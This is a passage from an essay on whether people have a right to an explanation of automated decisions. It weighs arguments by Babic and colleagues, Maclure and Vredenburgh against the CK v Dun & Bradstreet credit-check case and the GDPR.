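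Babic and colleagues apply the distinction to a patient called Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. They think Tom should be told how the queue weighs patients' need, their chance of surviving the operation and the years of life they could gain, and that it takes no account of race. Suppose the first 50 places all went to older White patients in poor health, and the next 50 to healthy young Black patients. Anyone could see from the queue itself, without understanding the algorithm, that this would be very hard to justify. Babic and colleagues want people rather than programs to write such justifications, and think the case for requiring these justifications is strongest when a decision is sensitive or distributes something scarce.

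They support their view with a comparison from law. An American appeals court normally asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether her stated reasons are sound. It doesn't try to find out what actually led to her decision, and she may not know herself. They conclude that a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

This argument is persuasive about policies but much less so about CK's case. Even if Dun & Bradstreet could have shown that its system predicted unpaid bills well and treated different groups fairly, that would not have told her why she failed the check despite a very good rating. She needed to know what had happened in her case to find out whether a good policy covered it.

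The legal comparison also supports her more than Babic and colleagues allow. A trial judge gives reasons before anyone appeals, but a company using a credit model has to write its justification after the customer complains, because the model's output doesn't include one. *Chenery* stops American agencies from defending their decisions with new reasons written afterwards. Under discrimination law, too, whether a refusal is lawful often depends on what actually caused it.

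Babic and colleagues could answer that a fresh review of CK's application on its merits would have been enough. If she was a good risk, a human reviewer would have given her the contract without learning why the system had rejected her. That answer works for someone who only wants a phone, but it leaves the fault in place for the next customer, and CK's legal complaint was about more than the phone.

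### Can institutions make up for opaque deciders?

Jocelyn Maclure doubts that AI should be compared with individual minds. In *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021), he accepts that individual people reason badly and don't always know why they decide as they do, but argues that institutions compensate by requiring officials to state reasons in public, letting others challenge those reasons and allowing appeals. An opaque model would undercut these arrangements because neither a person who wants to appeal nor the judge who hears her would have any reasons to examine. Maclure concludes that the law should require organisations to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's rights, opportunities or well-being.

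A critic can reply that organisations could use the same arrangements for a model. They could publish and defend the rule it is supposed to apply, test whether the model follows it, and let a person reconsider any refusal. That person would give her own reasons, which an appeal court could examine. Maclure accepts some of this, since he thinks institutional solutions are often more trustworthy than technical ones. The GDPR already lets people in many such cases ask for human intervention. But human review works only if the reviewer decides the case afresh. Reviewers who are given unexplained scores and little time for each case will probably confirm most of the scores.

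Maclure's case for a legal duty is strongest for public authorities. A court or benefits office that starts relying on an opaque model may stop giving public reasons for its decisions. The company that rejected Meister didn't have to give her any reasons, so a model could hardly have taken them away. The GDPR and the AI Act, however, also bind private companies that previously owed most people no explanation.

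### Speaking up for oneself

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends the right on different grounds in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people whose lives depend on an institution they can't easily avoid or influence have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests to those who decide about them. Before a decision, they need to know the rules well enough to plan. Afterwards, they need to know how the institution applied the rules, so that they can point out a mistake or object to the rules themselves. The CJEU reasoned in much the same way about the second need when it linked explanations to the right to contest a decision.

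One serious objection is that individuals are badly placed to use what they learn. A borrower who is told she was refused because of her income can't tell whether the lender treats other people with the same income differently. A regulator with access to thousands of applications could find out, and would probably protect more people for the same money. Explanations may also burden the people they are supposed to help, who have to read them, judge them and decide whether to challenge the decision, often without a lawyer.

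This is a good reason to have regulators as well, but a regulator studying thousands of applications may not notice that one customer's rating contradicts the decision to refuse her. CK had good reason to notice, and her complaint exposed the contradiction. She also needed a data protection authority, three courts and an expert to get as far as she did. When the CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after her first victory, it sent the case back to Vienna, where a judge still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell her.
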